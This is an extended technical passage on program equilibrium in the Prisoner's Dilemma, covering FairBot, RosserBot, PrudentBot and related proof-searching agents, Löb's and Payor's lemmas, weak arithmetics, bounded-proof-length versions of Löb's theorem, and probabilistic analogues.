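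| **Internal necessitation:** □φ → □□φ | necessitation becomes a theorem of the system | 6 | no |

*Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) states Löb's theorem for any system that meets conditions of this kind, not just the one Löb was studying. According to *A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi, 2019), necessitation holds for every formula that correctly represents which sentences are provable, but whether the other two conditions hold depends on how the formula expresses provability.

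The proof of Payor's lemma uses distribution only to get from a proved implication φ→ψ to □φ→□ψ. Kurahashi treats this step as a separate condition and shows that it is weaker than distribution. If it replaces distribution, Löb's theorem can fail even when the other conditions hold. The agents that use the lemma still refer to each other, so their definitions need self-reference even though the lemma's proof does not.

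### A precaution that breaks the argument

Two copies of FairBot are no longer guaranteed to cooperate if the program is changed to also check for proofs that its opponent defects. The modified program goes through all proofs in order and cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates before any proof that its opponent defects. The guarantee is lost even though PA, if it is consistent, never proves both.

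Call the program RosserBot, after the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who used this idea to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Let □ᴿφ say that some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. Assadi and Salehi (2020), in *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences*, prove two facts that apply to PA if it is consistent:

- If PA proves φ, it also proves □ᴿφ.
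- If PA proves ¬φ, it also proves ¬□ᴿφ.

The second fact holds for □ᴿ because, given a proof of ¬φ, PA only has to check that none of the finitely many smaller numbers codes a proof of φ. It does not hold for the ordinary □. When φ is ⊥, PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥, which is equivalent to □ᴿ⊥→⊥. If Löb's theorem held for □ᴿ, PA would also prove ⊥. So Löb's theorem fails for □ᴿ, even though □ᴿ and □ are true of exactly the same sentences.

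Let h be "RosserBot cooperates with its copy", so that h ↔ □ᴿh. By the two facts, every sentence that PA proves or refutes satisfies this equation, whereas FairBot's equation, h ↔ □h, has only one solution. RosserBot's equation therefore doesn't determine whether the bot cooperates, which may depend on details such as the order in which it lists proofs. A theorem in Kurahashi (2021), *Some observations on the FGH theorem*, implies that for some orders, a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes also satisfies the equation.

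The Löbian argument fails for RosserBot because PA can no longer derive □h→h from the program's code. A proof of h makes RosserBot cooperate only if no proof of ¬h comes first, and PA cannot rule out an earlier proof of ¬h without assuming its own consistency. A blunter precaution is to have FairBot also require that PA be consistent, which is true but not provable in PA. The result is then definite. FairBot's equation against a copy is x ↔ □x ∧ ¬□⊥, which makes x false at level 0, so □x is false at every later level and the copies defect.

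RosserBot does have one advantage. PA proves that RosserBot defects against DefectBot, whereas the same result about FairBot requires PA+1.

Logicians have built many versions of □ᴿ by listing the proofs in different orders. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) reports that some satisfy distribution and others satisfy internal necessitation. None can satisfy both, because Löb's theorem would then hold. Payor's lemma still holds for the versions that satisfy distribution. So if E is "everyone cooperates" and each agent in a group cooperates when □ᴿ(□ᴿE→E) holds, they will all cooperate.

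These agents are exploitable, however. Suppose one of them meets DefectBot. PA proves each of these lines:

1. ¬E, because DefectBot defects.
2. ¬□ᴿE, by the second fact above.
3. □ᴿE → E, because its "if" part is false.
4. □ᴿ(□ᴿE→E), by the first fact above.

The agent therefore cooperates with DefectBot. With the ordinary □, PA cannot derive line 2, so this vacuous proof fails for the same rule.

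### How weak the arithmetic can be

PA is much stronger than the argument requires. *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb* (2018) notes that all three conditions on □ hold in S¹₂, Samuel Buss's weak theory of arithmetic designed for polynomial-time computation.

Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is weaker still. It has no induction axioms and cannot even prove that x + y = y + x. But Pavel Pudlák showed that Q can define an initial segment of its numbers, called a cut, on which the axioms of S¹₂ hold. Visser (2026) explains in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* that this is enough to show that Q proves φ whenever it proves □φ→φ.

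Visser also considers PA⁻, which has the usual algebraic rules for addition, multiplication and order but no induction. If proofs have a suitable numerical coding, PA⁻ satisfies necessitation and distribution, and Löb's theorem holds as a rule. Visser does not establish internal necessitation for PA⁻, but the five-line argument about FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ needs it only to prove Löb's theorem. Since PA⁻ already has Löb's theorem as a rule, the argument works there too. The system must still be able to verify that each program cooperates when it finds the required proof. For agents defined by formulas, this is part of the definition.

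Other results may not carry over to PA⁻. Visser's logic for PA⁻ guarantees that a system of fully modalized equations has at most one solution up to provable equivalence, but not that a solution can be written without self-reference. PA proves that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to PA's own consistency, but Visser considers it very implausible that PA⁻ can prove the corresponding equivalence. The level calculation relies on such equivalences, so a designer who uses PA⁻ would have to justify it again. The argument that reduced CIMCIC to FairBot may not carry over either, because it used internal necessitation.

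The logician Georg Kreisel objected to results about systems this weak because he thought a formula cannot express provability in a system that cannot prove basic facts about proofs. Visser replies that the formula can get its meaning from the natural numbers, whatever a particular system proves about it. The objection is even less convincing for FairBot, because □φ describes a search that the program carries out.

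Some systems are too weak. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) describes a consistent theory that proves ¬□⊥. Löb's theorem fails in any such theory for the same reason that it fails for □ᴿ, so FairBot loses its guarantee of cooperation. Showing that a system cannot prove its own consistency is not enough to establish Löb's theorem for it. Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson proved in 1976, under certain assumptions about how proofs are coded, that PA⁻ cannot prove the consistency of even a toy system with two sentences, one axiom and one rule, but their method, unlike Pudlák's, does not yield Löb's theorem.

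### Agents that use different proof systems

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues give a sufficient condition: the Löbian argument works in some system S, each agent's system proves everything S proves, and S proves that each agent's system does so.

One example uses two systems that contradict each other. FairBot₁ uses PA+¬Con(PA), which adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and FairBot₂ uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. The first system is still consistent if PA is, since otherwise PA would prove its own consistency.

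Write □₁ and □₂ for provability in the two systems, and keep □ for provability in PA. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves:

1. □(A∧B) → (□₁B ∧ □₂A), because both systems contain PA.
2. (□₁B ∧ □₂A) → (A∧B), by the two programs' rules.
3. □(A∧B) → (A∧B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A∧B, by Löb's theorem from line 3.

Each FairBot can find the proof it needs because its own system contains PA. Neither has to accept the other's extra axiom, or even assume that the other's system is consistent. A FairBot that uses the set theory ZFC can cooperate with one that uses PA in the same way, once arithmetic statements are translated into set theory.

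Neither programmer needs to have chosen the common system. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* describes how to find it when each agent's system adds finitely many axioms to PA. A statement is provable in every system exactly when it follows from PA plus the axiom that at least one system's added axioms are all true. In the example, this axiom is the tautology "PA is inconsistent or PA is consistent", so the two systems have exactly PA in common.

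### Cooperation without protection

An agent's proof system can support cooperation and still leave the agent open to exploitation. Visser points out that formulas unrelated to proof also satisfy the conditions on □, such as x = x, which is true of everything. A FairBot that used this formula as its test would cooperate with everyone.

PA+¬Con(PA) gives a less artificial example. Suppose the opponent cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. PA+¬Con(PA) has the inconsistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that the opponent cooperates. FairBot₁ finds the proof and cooperates. PA is in fact consistent, so the opponent defects and gets 3, while FairBot₁ gets 0.

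The level calculation shows which other opponents FairBot₁ misjudges. "PA+¬Con(PA) proves φ" can be written □(□⊥→φ). Since □⊥ is true only at level 0, this statement is true at the later levels exactly when φ is true at level 0. FairBot₁ therefore treats every modal agent according to what that agent does at level 0, whatever it does afterwards:

| Opponent | Its action at level 0 | Its actual action | FairBot with PA | FairBot with PA+¬Con(PA) |
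|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot with PA+1 | C | C | C | C |
| Cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent | C | D | D | **C** |

The soundness of an agent's own proof system protects it, so FairBot₁'s bad axiom does not endanger FairBot₂. FairBot₂ cooperates because PA+1 proves that FairBot₁ cooperates, and if PA+1 is sound, FairBot₁ does cooperate.

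Full soundness guarantees this protection, but if the opponent's program always halts, it is enough for FairBot's system to contain PA and be consistent. If such a program defects, PA can prove that it defects by tracing the computation, so a consistent system containing PA cannot also prove that it cooperates. This argument does not apply to the exploiter in the table, because it searches for a contradiction in PA without any limit and would never halt without an oracle.

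Against modal agents with unlimited searches, FairBot's system must be Σ₁-sound, not just consistent. This means that whenever it proves that some search succeeds, the search does succeed. PA+¬Con(PA) is not Σ₁-sound, because it proves that a search for a contradiction in PA succeeds. Assadi and Salehi show that when a Σ₁-sound system proves a statement from a larger class, called Π₂, that statement is also true. This class includes every combination of claims that particular searches succeed or fail. The statement that a modal agent takes a given action is always such a combination, so Σ₁-soundness protects FairBot against all modal agents.

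No agent can verify this protection using only its own proof system. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of consistency, and *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σ_n-definable theories* (Chao and Seraji, 2016) proves that no Σ₁-sound theory of arithmetic with a computably listable set of theorems can prove its own Σ₁-soundness. The result covers theories even weaker than Q, so using a weaker system does not avoid the problem. The designer must judge from outside whether the system is sound. FairBot doesn't need to prove this, because its rule is to act on a proof without first proving that its proofs are reliable.

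### Logics designed to avoid Löb's theorem

The tiling problem made Löb's theorem look like an obstacle, and some researchers have tried to do without it. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, considers logics in which □ stands for what an agent believes or knows instead of what it can prove. The usual logics of belief assume that an agent never believes a contradiction. If Löb's theorem also holds for belief, that assumption can be used to prove that the agent does believe one, by the same argument as for ¬□ᴿ⊥. Provability logic avoids this because it doesn't make that assumption.

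Ahrenbach calls a logic Löb-safe if every such operator lacks either one of the four assumptions behind Löb's theorem or the assumption of consistency. His own logics drop internal necessitation, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. One of them instead requires that an agent believe φ only if its beliefs don't rule out that it *knows* φ. He argues that this describes a cautious, humanlike reasoner better than the standard logics do.

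Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents that reason this way would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The results about □ᴿ answer part of this question. A version of □ᴿ that satisfies distribution also has the other properties Ahrenbach wants for belief on its own: it is provably consistent, obeys necessitation, and lacks internal necessitation. If FairBot uses this version as its test, the equation for a match against a copy no longer determines whether the two cooperate. If the agents instead use the rule based on Payor's lemma, they cooperate with each other but also with DefectBot. Neither rule both guarantees cooperation with a copy and protects against defectors, as ordinary provability does for FairBot.

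The knowledge half of these logics has a more basic problem. Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, along with necessitation for knowledge, and insists that the logic allow self-referential sentences. Write Kφ for "the agent knows φ", and let λ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know λ". The logic then proves:

1. λ ↔ ¬Kλ, by the choice of λ.
2. Kλ → λ, because whatever the agent knows is true.
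3. ¬Kλ, because by lines 1 and 2, Kλ would imply its own negation.
4. λ, from lines 1 and 3.
5. Kλ, by necessitation from line 4.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The derivation is a version of the knower paradox, and it uses neither Löb's theorem nor internal necessitation. A logic can therefore be Löb-safe by Ahrenbach's definition and still be inconsistent once it contains such a sentence. Avoiding the paradox would require restricting self-reference, necessitation or the axiom that knowledge is true.

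Ahrenbach also mentions that one could keep Löb's theorem and give up the general claim that an agent's knowledge is true or its beliefs consistent. The logician Raymond Smullyan called such reasoners modest, because they trust the conclusions they have reached but have no general confidence in their own reasoning. FairBot is modest in this sense. Ahrenbach thinks that giving up the truth of knowledge would need a strong philosophical defence, but a program that only searches for proofs gives up nothing, since PA never had a general guarantee of its own soundness.

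## Limiting the length of proofs

FairBot(k) follows the same rule as FairBot but searches only proofs of at most k symbols. There are finitely many such proofs, so the search always ends.

The limit does not weaken FairBot's protection, because if PA is sound, FairBot(k) cooperates only with opponents that cooperate, whatever k is. But a low limit can prevent cooperation. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. If k is smaller than the length of the sentence that FairBot(k) has to prove, it defects even against CooperateBot and its own copy. A somewhat larger limit is enough for CooperateBot, whose cooperation can be proved directly from its code. Proving that FairBot(k) cooperates with its own copy requires a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length.

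### One proof for every limit

□ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. Löb's theorem fails if we simply fix a number k and replace □ with □ₖ. The theorem would then say that if PA proves □ₖφ→φ, PA proves φ, but PA proves □ₖφ→φ for every φ, even a contradiction. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, PA proves φ and therefore the implication. If it has none, PA can check the finite list of candidate proofs and prove ¬□ₖφ, which also gives the implication.

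Critch avoided this by requiring a single proof that covers all large limits. He posted the result in 2016 as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* and published it in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*. Let φ[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy".

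**Bounded Löb theorem.** Suppose PA proves that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for every k greater than some k₁. Then there is a k₂ such that for every k greater than k₂, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

If φ[k] is a contradiction, the premise now says that PA proves its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

The theorem applies to two copies of FairBot(k). If "FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy" has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy finds it and cooperates. This follows from the code in the same way for every k, so PA proves it for all k. When k exceeds k₂, the proof each copy needs fits within its limit, so both cooperate.

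### Counting the symbols

Critch's proof makes four assumptions about how efficient the proof system is. Duclaux and colleagues did not have to assume any of them for their own system:

| Critch's assumption | In the system of Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The system can express every computable function | True, because the system contains PA |
| Writing the number k takes about log k symbols | True, because they write numbers in binary |
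| The system can abbreviate long expressions | Not needed |
| If φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can verify this with a proof whose length is proportional to ℓ | Replaced by a theorem that allows a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ |

The last row is internal necessitation with proof length taken into account. PA proves □φ→□□φ because it can check any given proof, but writing out that check also takes symbols. Let P(ℓ) be the most symbols needed to verify a proof of ℓ symbols.

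To see where this price matters, choose a second limit j that is much smaller than k, for instance (log k)². The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ[k] equivalent to "if ψ[k] has a proof of at most j symbols, then φ[k]". PA proves each of these lines for all sufficiently large k:

1. ψ[k] ↔ (□ⱼψ[k] → φ[k]), by the diagonal lemma.
2. If □ⱼψ[k], then the sentence □ⱼψ[k] → φ[k] has a proof of little more than j symbols, which joins the proof of ψ[k] to line 1.
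3. If □ⱼψ[k], then the sentence □ⱼψ[k] has a proof of at most P(j) symbols, by internal necessitation.
4. □ⱼψ[k] → □ₖφ[k], because joining the proofs in lines 2 and 3 gives a proof of φ[k], **and its length, about j + P(j), is less than k**.
5. □ₖφ[k] → φ[k], by the assumption of the theorem.
6. □ⱼψ[k] → φ[k], from lines 4 and 5.
7. ψ[k], from lines 1 and 6.
8. □ⱼψ[k], because one proof of line 7 covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, which is less than j when k is large.
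9. φ[k], from lines 6 and 8.

A single proof also establishes line 9 for all large k. Applying it to a particular k again adds about log k symbols, so the resulting proof fits within k symbols once k is large enough.

If P(j) is proportional to j, the length in line 4 is roughly a multiple of (log k)². If P has degree 16, the length is roughly the 32nd power of log k. Both are eventually smaller than k, because k outgrows every fixed power of its logarithm. The theorem therefore doesn't need Critch's linear bound. The proofs that must be verified are so much shorter than k that the verification can be inefficient.

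### Programs with different code and different limits

Critch also gave a criterion for programs that are not copies. Let G be an increasing function. A program A(m) with limit m is G-fair if PA proves that A(m) cooperates with X whenever "X cooperates with A(m)" has a proof of at most m + G(length of X's code) symbols. Critch proved that if G grows fast enough, for any two G-fair programs A and B there is a number r such that A(m) and B(n) cooperate whenever m and n are both greater than r.

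The allowance G is there because a longer opponent takes more symbols to describe. Suppose A's limit is 1,000 symbols and B's limit is a number with 2,000 binary digits. B's code contains that number, so A can't write the sentence "B cooperates with A" within 1,000 symbols if it has to spell the number out. The allowance makes A's limit grow with the length of B's code.

The proof applies the bounded theorem to the statement E[k], "A(m) and B(n) cooperate with each other for all m and n greater than k". Suppose E[k] has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. Applying E[k] to a particular m and n lengthens the proof by a multiple of log m + log n. Since m is greater than k, half of A(m)'s basic limit covers the proof of E[k]. The other half covers the symbols for m, and the allowance covers those for n. A(m) therefore finds a proof that B(n) cooperates, and so it cooperates too. B(n) cooperates for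 the same reason, so E[k] is true. Critch's theorem allows a limit f(k) in place of k, and setting f(k) = k/2 shows that E[k] holds for all large k.

### The gap in the published proof

In July 2026 Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night for the mathematician Lionel Levine. Levine then had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, check whether the problems were well posed and open. While checking one about the bounded Löb theorem, Sol found a gap in the proof Critch had published seven years earlier and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on July 28.

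Levine calls the condition that the theorem needs "internal domination". This probably means that PA must be able to *prove* that the limit f(k) eventually exceeds the length in line 4. Because line 4 is a step inside PA, it cannot use an inequality that is true but unprovable in PA.

An artificial limit shows that the difference matters. Let f(k) equal k as long as PA has no proof of a contradiction with k symbols or fewer. If there is such a proof, let f(k) be one less than the length of the shortest one. If PA is consistent, f(k) is always k. But whether or not PA is consistent, by definition no proof of a contradiction has f(k) symbols or fewer, and PA can prove this for all k at once. So PA proves that if a contradiction has a proof of f(k) symbols or fewer, then the contradiction is true. A theorem that required only that f(k) in fact grow fast enough would therefore imply that PA is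 inconsistent. RosserBot caused a similar problem, because the definition of its proof search also made a form of consistency provable.

The result that two FairBots cooperate still holds after the correction, because their limit on proof length is k itself, and PA can prove that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k.

Lean proofs of the theorem appeared the same year. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a workshop paper, covered nine programs and the 45 matches between them, and an automated pipeline reproved 40 of the results. According to Levine, the paper's version of the bounded theorem uses a purpose-built proof calculus. In November, Duclaux and colleagues proved the theorem for their system based on PA. They first proved the theorem and the cooperation of two FairBots by assuming that internal necessitation has a suitable bound. Proving that assumption then took 96,000 of the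 project's 159,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code.

### Failed searches

The bounded Löb theorem guarantees that certain proof searches succeed, but some programs also need a proof that another program's search fails. If the search had no length limit, PA could not prove this without proving its own consistency. When the search is limited to proofs of at most k symbols, PA can always prove such a failure by checking every candidate, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with k. A program that searches only proofs of up to k symbols needs a much shorter proof, which may not exist.

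Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects.

1. Suppose such a proof exists. Then AntiBot finds it and cooperates. But PA is sound, so AntiBot also defects, which is impossible.
2. So no such proof exists. The search fails, and AntiBot defects.
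3. "AntiBot defects against its copy" is therefore true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer.
4. If PA had a short proof that the search fails, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that AntiBot defects. So any proof of the failure must itself have almost k symbols or more.

AntiBot's sentence is a bounded version of Gödel's "this sentence is not provable". PA proves it, but only with a proof too long for AntiBot to find.

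The general difficulty is that proving a bounded proof search fails also proves a bounded form of PA's consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. Any sentence can be proved from a contradiction in a few more lines. So if PA had a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k, every search with limit k for a proof of a reasonably short sentence would succeed. A proof that such a search fails can therefore be extended by a few lines to a proof of Con(n) for some n just below k.

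Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols for some positive constant ε. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether about n symbols are enough. Even a factor of two matters here, because a proof of 2n symbols would be too long for a program whose limit is close to n.

The outcome of FairBot(k) against CupodTrollBot(k), for example, depends on this question. CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CUPOD(k). FairBot(k) has different code, so CupodTrollBot(k) finds no such proof and cooperates. PA can easily prove that the two programs' code differs, but FairBot(k) needs a proof that CupodTrollBot(k) finds no proof that they are the same, which again requires Con(n) for an n close to k. If that proof fits within k symbols, both cooperate; otherwise, FairBot(k) defects against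 a program that cooperates with it.

Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs, which make 78 matches when each also plays its own copy. They determined the outcomes of 69 for all large k. In each of the other nine, FairBot(k) or CIMCIC(k) faces a program that might cooperate only because some search fails. If PA has no proof of Con(n) with about n symbols, FairBot or CIMCIC defects in all nine and the other program cooperates. If such proofs exist, the nine matches remain undecided, because each depends on whether one or more particular proofs (two for CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k), for example) fit within the limit.

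### PrudentBot with a limit

To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's proof search fails against DefectBot. The original PrudentBot proves this in PA+1. In 2022, Critch and colleagues asked how a version with a limit on proof length would behave. Duclaux and colleagues responded with PrudentBot(k), which searches for both of its proofs in the same system and with the same length limit k.

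Against FairBot(k), the match goes as follows:

1. FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot, so what PrudentBot(k) has to prove is true.
2. It is true because a search with limit k fails, so proving it requires Con(n) for an n just below k.
3. If that proof doesn't fit within k symbols, PrudentBot(k) defects. The sentence that FairBot(k) tries to prove is then false, so FairBot(k) defects too.
4. If the proofs that both programs need do fit, both cooperate.

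PrudentBot(k) has the same two possible outcomes against its own copy. Its results against seven opponents, for large k and with PrudentBot's action first, are:

| Opponent | If the proofs of failure don't fit | If they fit |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot(k) | D, D | **C, C** |
| PrudentBot(k) | D, D | **C, C** |
| CIMCIC(k) | D, D | **C, C** |
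| CUPOD(k) | D, C | D, D |
| DIMDID(k) | D, C | D, D |

CUPOD and DIMDID cooperate unless they find the proof they search for. If the proofs of failure fit within the length limit, these programs also find that proof and defect, so PrudentBot(k) can no longer exploit them.

The middle column gives the same results against FairBot and the copy as the variant of PrudentBot that used PA for both conditions without a limit. In that case the remedy was a stronger system. Here a designer can get a similar effect from a second, much larger limit. Let PrudentBot search k symbols for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, but K symbols for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Choose K large enough to hold a proof that goes through every candidate of k symbols, and let the program calculate K from k so that its code stays short. PA can then prove that the longer search succeeds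 against FairBot(k), whichever of these is the case:

- **FairBot(k) finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates.** Going through all the candidates proves this within K symbols, and so proves that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot.
- **FairBot(k) finds such a proof.** PA also has a short proof that DefectBot defects, so it has a contradiction of little more than k symbols. With a few more lines, it proves that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot, again within K symbols.

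The proof in PA works whichever case holds, so it doesn't require proving any consistency statement. The rest of the argument is the same as for two FairBots with different code. The bounded Löb theorem gives mutual cooperation for all large k, whatever the answer about Con(n). The argument also works for two copies of this PrudentBot, because each defects against DefectBot when its shorter search fails. This PrudentBot still defects against CooperateBot, and no opponent can exploit it. But the longer search takes far more computation, and the original difficulty returns against a FairBot whose own limit is close to K.

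### How large k must be

FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot at every k, and the result for FairBot(k) against CUPOD(k) also holds at every k, because neither result depends on the length of any proof. Two FairBots cooperate only when k is above some threshold, and nobody has given an explicit value for it. Duclaux and colleagues obtain one of the proofs they need from Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that the proof exists but doesn't bound its length.

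Even if j in line 4 could be as small as log₂ k, and verifying a proof of j symbols took exactly j¹⁶ symbols, the inequality would hold only once k was greater than about 3 × 10³². If the number of symbols needed for verification grew linearly with j, the inequality would hold at small values of k. These estimates apply only to this method of proof, and two FairBots may cooperate at much smaller limits if a shorter proof exists.

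Another way to lower the threshold is to use a rule based on Payor's lemma. Let E[k] now be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let T[k] be "if E[k] has a proof of at most k/2 symbols, then E[k]". Each agent cooperates if it finds a proof of T[k] with at most k symbols, so it doesn't need a proof of E[k] itself.

1. Suppose E[k] has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. A few more lines turn it into a proof of T[k], which has fewer than k symbols if k is large.
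2. Every agent then finds a proof of T[k] and cooperates, so E[k] is true.
3. Lines 1 and 2 together prove T[k] for all large k at once. Applying this proof to a particular k adds about log k symbols, so every agent finds it when k is large enough.

This argument never uses internal necessitation, so it avoids the degree-16 growth in proof length. The threshold depends mainly on how many symbols it takes to write out lines 1 and 2 in PA, including the facts about joining proofs together, and those symbols still need to be counted.

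Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem, MAIS-01. The general problem is to determine, given a proof of □φ→φ with k symbols, how long the shortest proof of φ can be in terms of k and the length of φ. Levine notes that if the answer were a polynomial with known constants, designers could calculate how large a limit their programs need, instead of knowing only that some limit is enough. The degree-16 result suggests that a polynomial bound exists for the system of Duclaux and colleagues, but it doesn't supply the constants. Levine proposes starting by running a limited proof search in a weak system for two specific programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for longer programs would help show whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of their code.

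## Probabilities and simulation in place of proofs

FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate. An agent without a proof may still be fairly confident that its opponent will cooperate, or may be able to run the opponent's program and see what it does. Probabilities are a poor substitute for proofs in the Löbian argument, while simulation works well but needs a different argument.

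### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Let P(φ) be the probability an agent assigns to the sentence φ, and write Bφ ("the agent believes φ") for P(φ) > p, where p is a fixed threshold such as 0.9. Agents that reason about each other's beliefs need sentences that mention P, and this allows self-reference. For example, an agent might have to judge the sentence "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%", which is true if the agent assigns it 29% and false if it assigns it 30%.

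Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz found a consistent way to handle such sentences in a draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). Under their reflection principle, if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. The agent therefore knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. Yudkowsky explains in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that the agent gives the sentence above a probability of almost exactly 30%, and thinks there is about a 30% chance that this probability is slightly below 30%. The draft proves that such an assignment of probabilities exists but doesn't show how to compute it.

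Any system that can prove that a contradiction has probability 0 also proves ¬B⊥. Löb's theorem therefore fails for B in that system, for the same reason it fails for RosserBot's test.

Two steps in the proof of Löb's theorem cause trouble. One is distribution, the step from believing x→y and x to believing y. Suppose an agent believes any statement it gives a probability above p. If p is 0.9, the agent can give x→y and x a probability of 0.91 each and y only 0.82, so it believes the first two but not y. In general, believing x→y and x guarantees only that y has a probability above 2p−1.

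Requiring certainty restores distribution, but then internal necessitation fails. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, study a theory that contains PA and applies the ordinary rules of probability to sentences that may themselves mention probability. They show that it becomes inconsistent if it also asserts that whatever has probability 1 certainly has probability 1. Write Kφ for P(φ) = 1, and let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". The extended theory proves:

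1. λ ↔ ¬Kλ, by the diagonal lemma.
2. Kλ → KKλ, by the added principle.
3. KKλ → K¬λ, by necessitation and distribution from line 1.
4. ¬Kλ, because by lines 2 and 3 both λ and ¬λ would otherwise have probability 1.
5. λ, from lines 1 and 4.
6. Kλ, by necessitation from line 5, which contradicts line 4.

Because of this failure, two agents that would cooperate if they expected cooperation may still both defect. Suppose each of two copies cooperates if and only if it believes that the other will, so that x ↔ Bx. If both are certain of cooperation, they cooperate, and if both are certain of defection, they defect. The equation holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether they reach the better outcome.

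### Payor's lemma with probabilities

Payor's lemma needs less than Löb's theorem does, and Demski gave a probabilistic version in a 2023 post, *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*. It uses two rules:

- **Necessitation.** If x is provable, so is Bx, because theorems have probability 1.
- **Weak distribution.** If x→y is provable, so is Bx→By, because y is then at least as probable as x.

**Probabilistic Payor's lemma.** If B(Bx→x)→x is provable, then x is provable.

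The proof is the same as for the original lemma, with B in place of □, except that the step deriving Bx → B(Bx→x) needs a new justification because full distribution fails for B. Weak distribution is enough for this step, since x logically implies Bx→x, and so Bx→x is at least as probable as x.

*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, a post by Yudhister Kumar, uses Payor's Lemma to design a group of agents, each with its own probability threshold. Let E be "everyone cooperates", and let BX mean that X has a probability above the highest threshold in the group. Each agent cooperates if it gives BE→E a probability above its own threshold. If BE→E clears the highest threshold, it clears them all, and everyone cooperates. So B(BE→E)→E holds, and the lemma then gives E.

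This argument compares a single probability with all the thresholds, so it works only if the agents assign the same probabilities. If their probabilities differ, we can use a technique from Critch's group theorem and let Bφ mean that every agent's probability for φ exceeds that agent's own threshold. This B still obeys both rules, so the group cooperates.

Assigning probability 1 to every sentence satisfies the rules, but that is useless. Demski therefore wanted to add two ordinary requirements on probability, that sentences the system refutes have probability 0 and that P(a) + P(b) = P(a∧b) + P(a∨b). He didn't know whether the rules were consistent with these requirements.

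Kumar argued that the 2013 logic satisfies both rules because it gives a sentence probability 1 exactly when the sentence is provable. Demski replied that probability 1 and provability don't always coincide. Let L be the sentence "L has a probability below 1". If P(L) were below 1, the reflection principle would make the agent certain of this, and so certain of L. L must therefore have probability 1, which makes it false, so a sound system can't prove it. In an edit marked "10/24", Kumar called the post's framing "somewhat confused" and asked readers not to take it literally, though he stood by some of the core intuitions.

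The theory of Cieśliński and colleagues answers Demski's question. It has necessitation as a rule, and it proves that if x→y has probability 1, then y is at least as probable as x. Together these imply weak distribution. The theory also contains both principles Demski wanted to add, and the three authors proved that it is consistent. So the lemma is sound, and agents whose probabilities obeyed this theory would cooperate with each other. As Kumar notes, however, no computer could calculate such probabilities exactly.

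### The same agents cooperate with DefectBot

The agents' rule can make them cooperate when the group contains a defector, although Kumar informally describes their strategy as cooperating only if there are no defectors. If one member of the group is DefectBot, the theory refutes E and therefore proves that P(E) = 0. It can then prove BE→E vacuously, so this sentence has probability 1 and the other agents all cooperate. DefectBot exploits them, just as it exploited the agents whose rule used □ᴿ.

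An agent could protect itself by also requiring a high probability for E. But then two copies can again be certain that both will defect, and therefore defect, so cooperation is no longer guaranteed. Neither rule gives both the guarantee and the protection that FairBot gets from proofs.

A commenter on Kumar's post considered less reliable agents, which cooperate only with some probability when their condition holds. If the theory assigns each of three agents at least a 90% chance of cooperating when its condition holds, the chance that all three then cooperate is at least 70%, whether or not their choices are independent. The lemma then shows only that the agents assign E a probability of about this size. Demski pointed out that this is much weaker than a proof of E, because whether the agents actually cooperate depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

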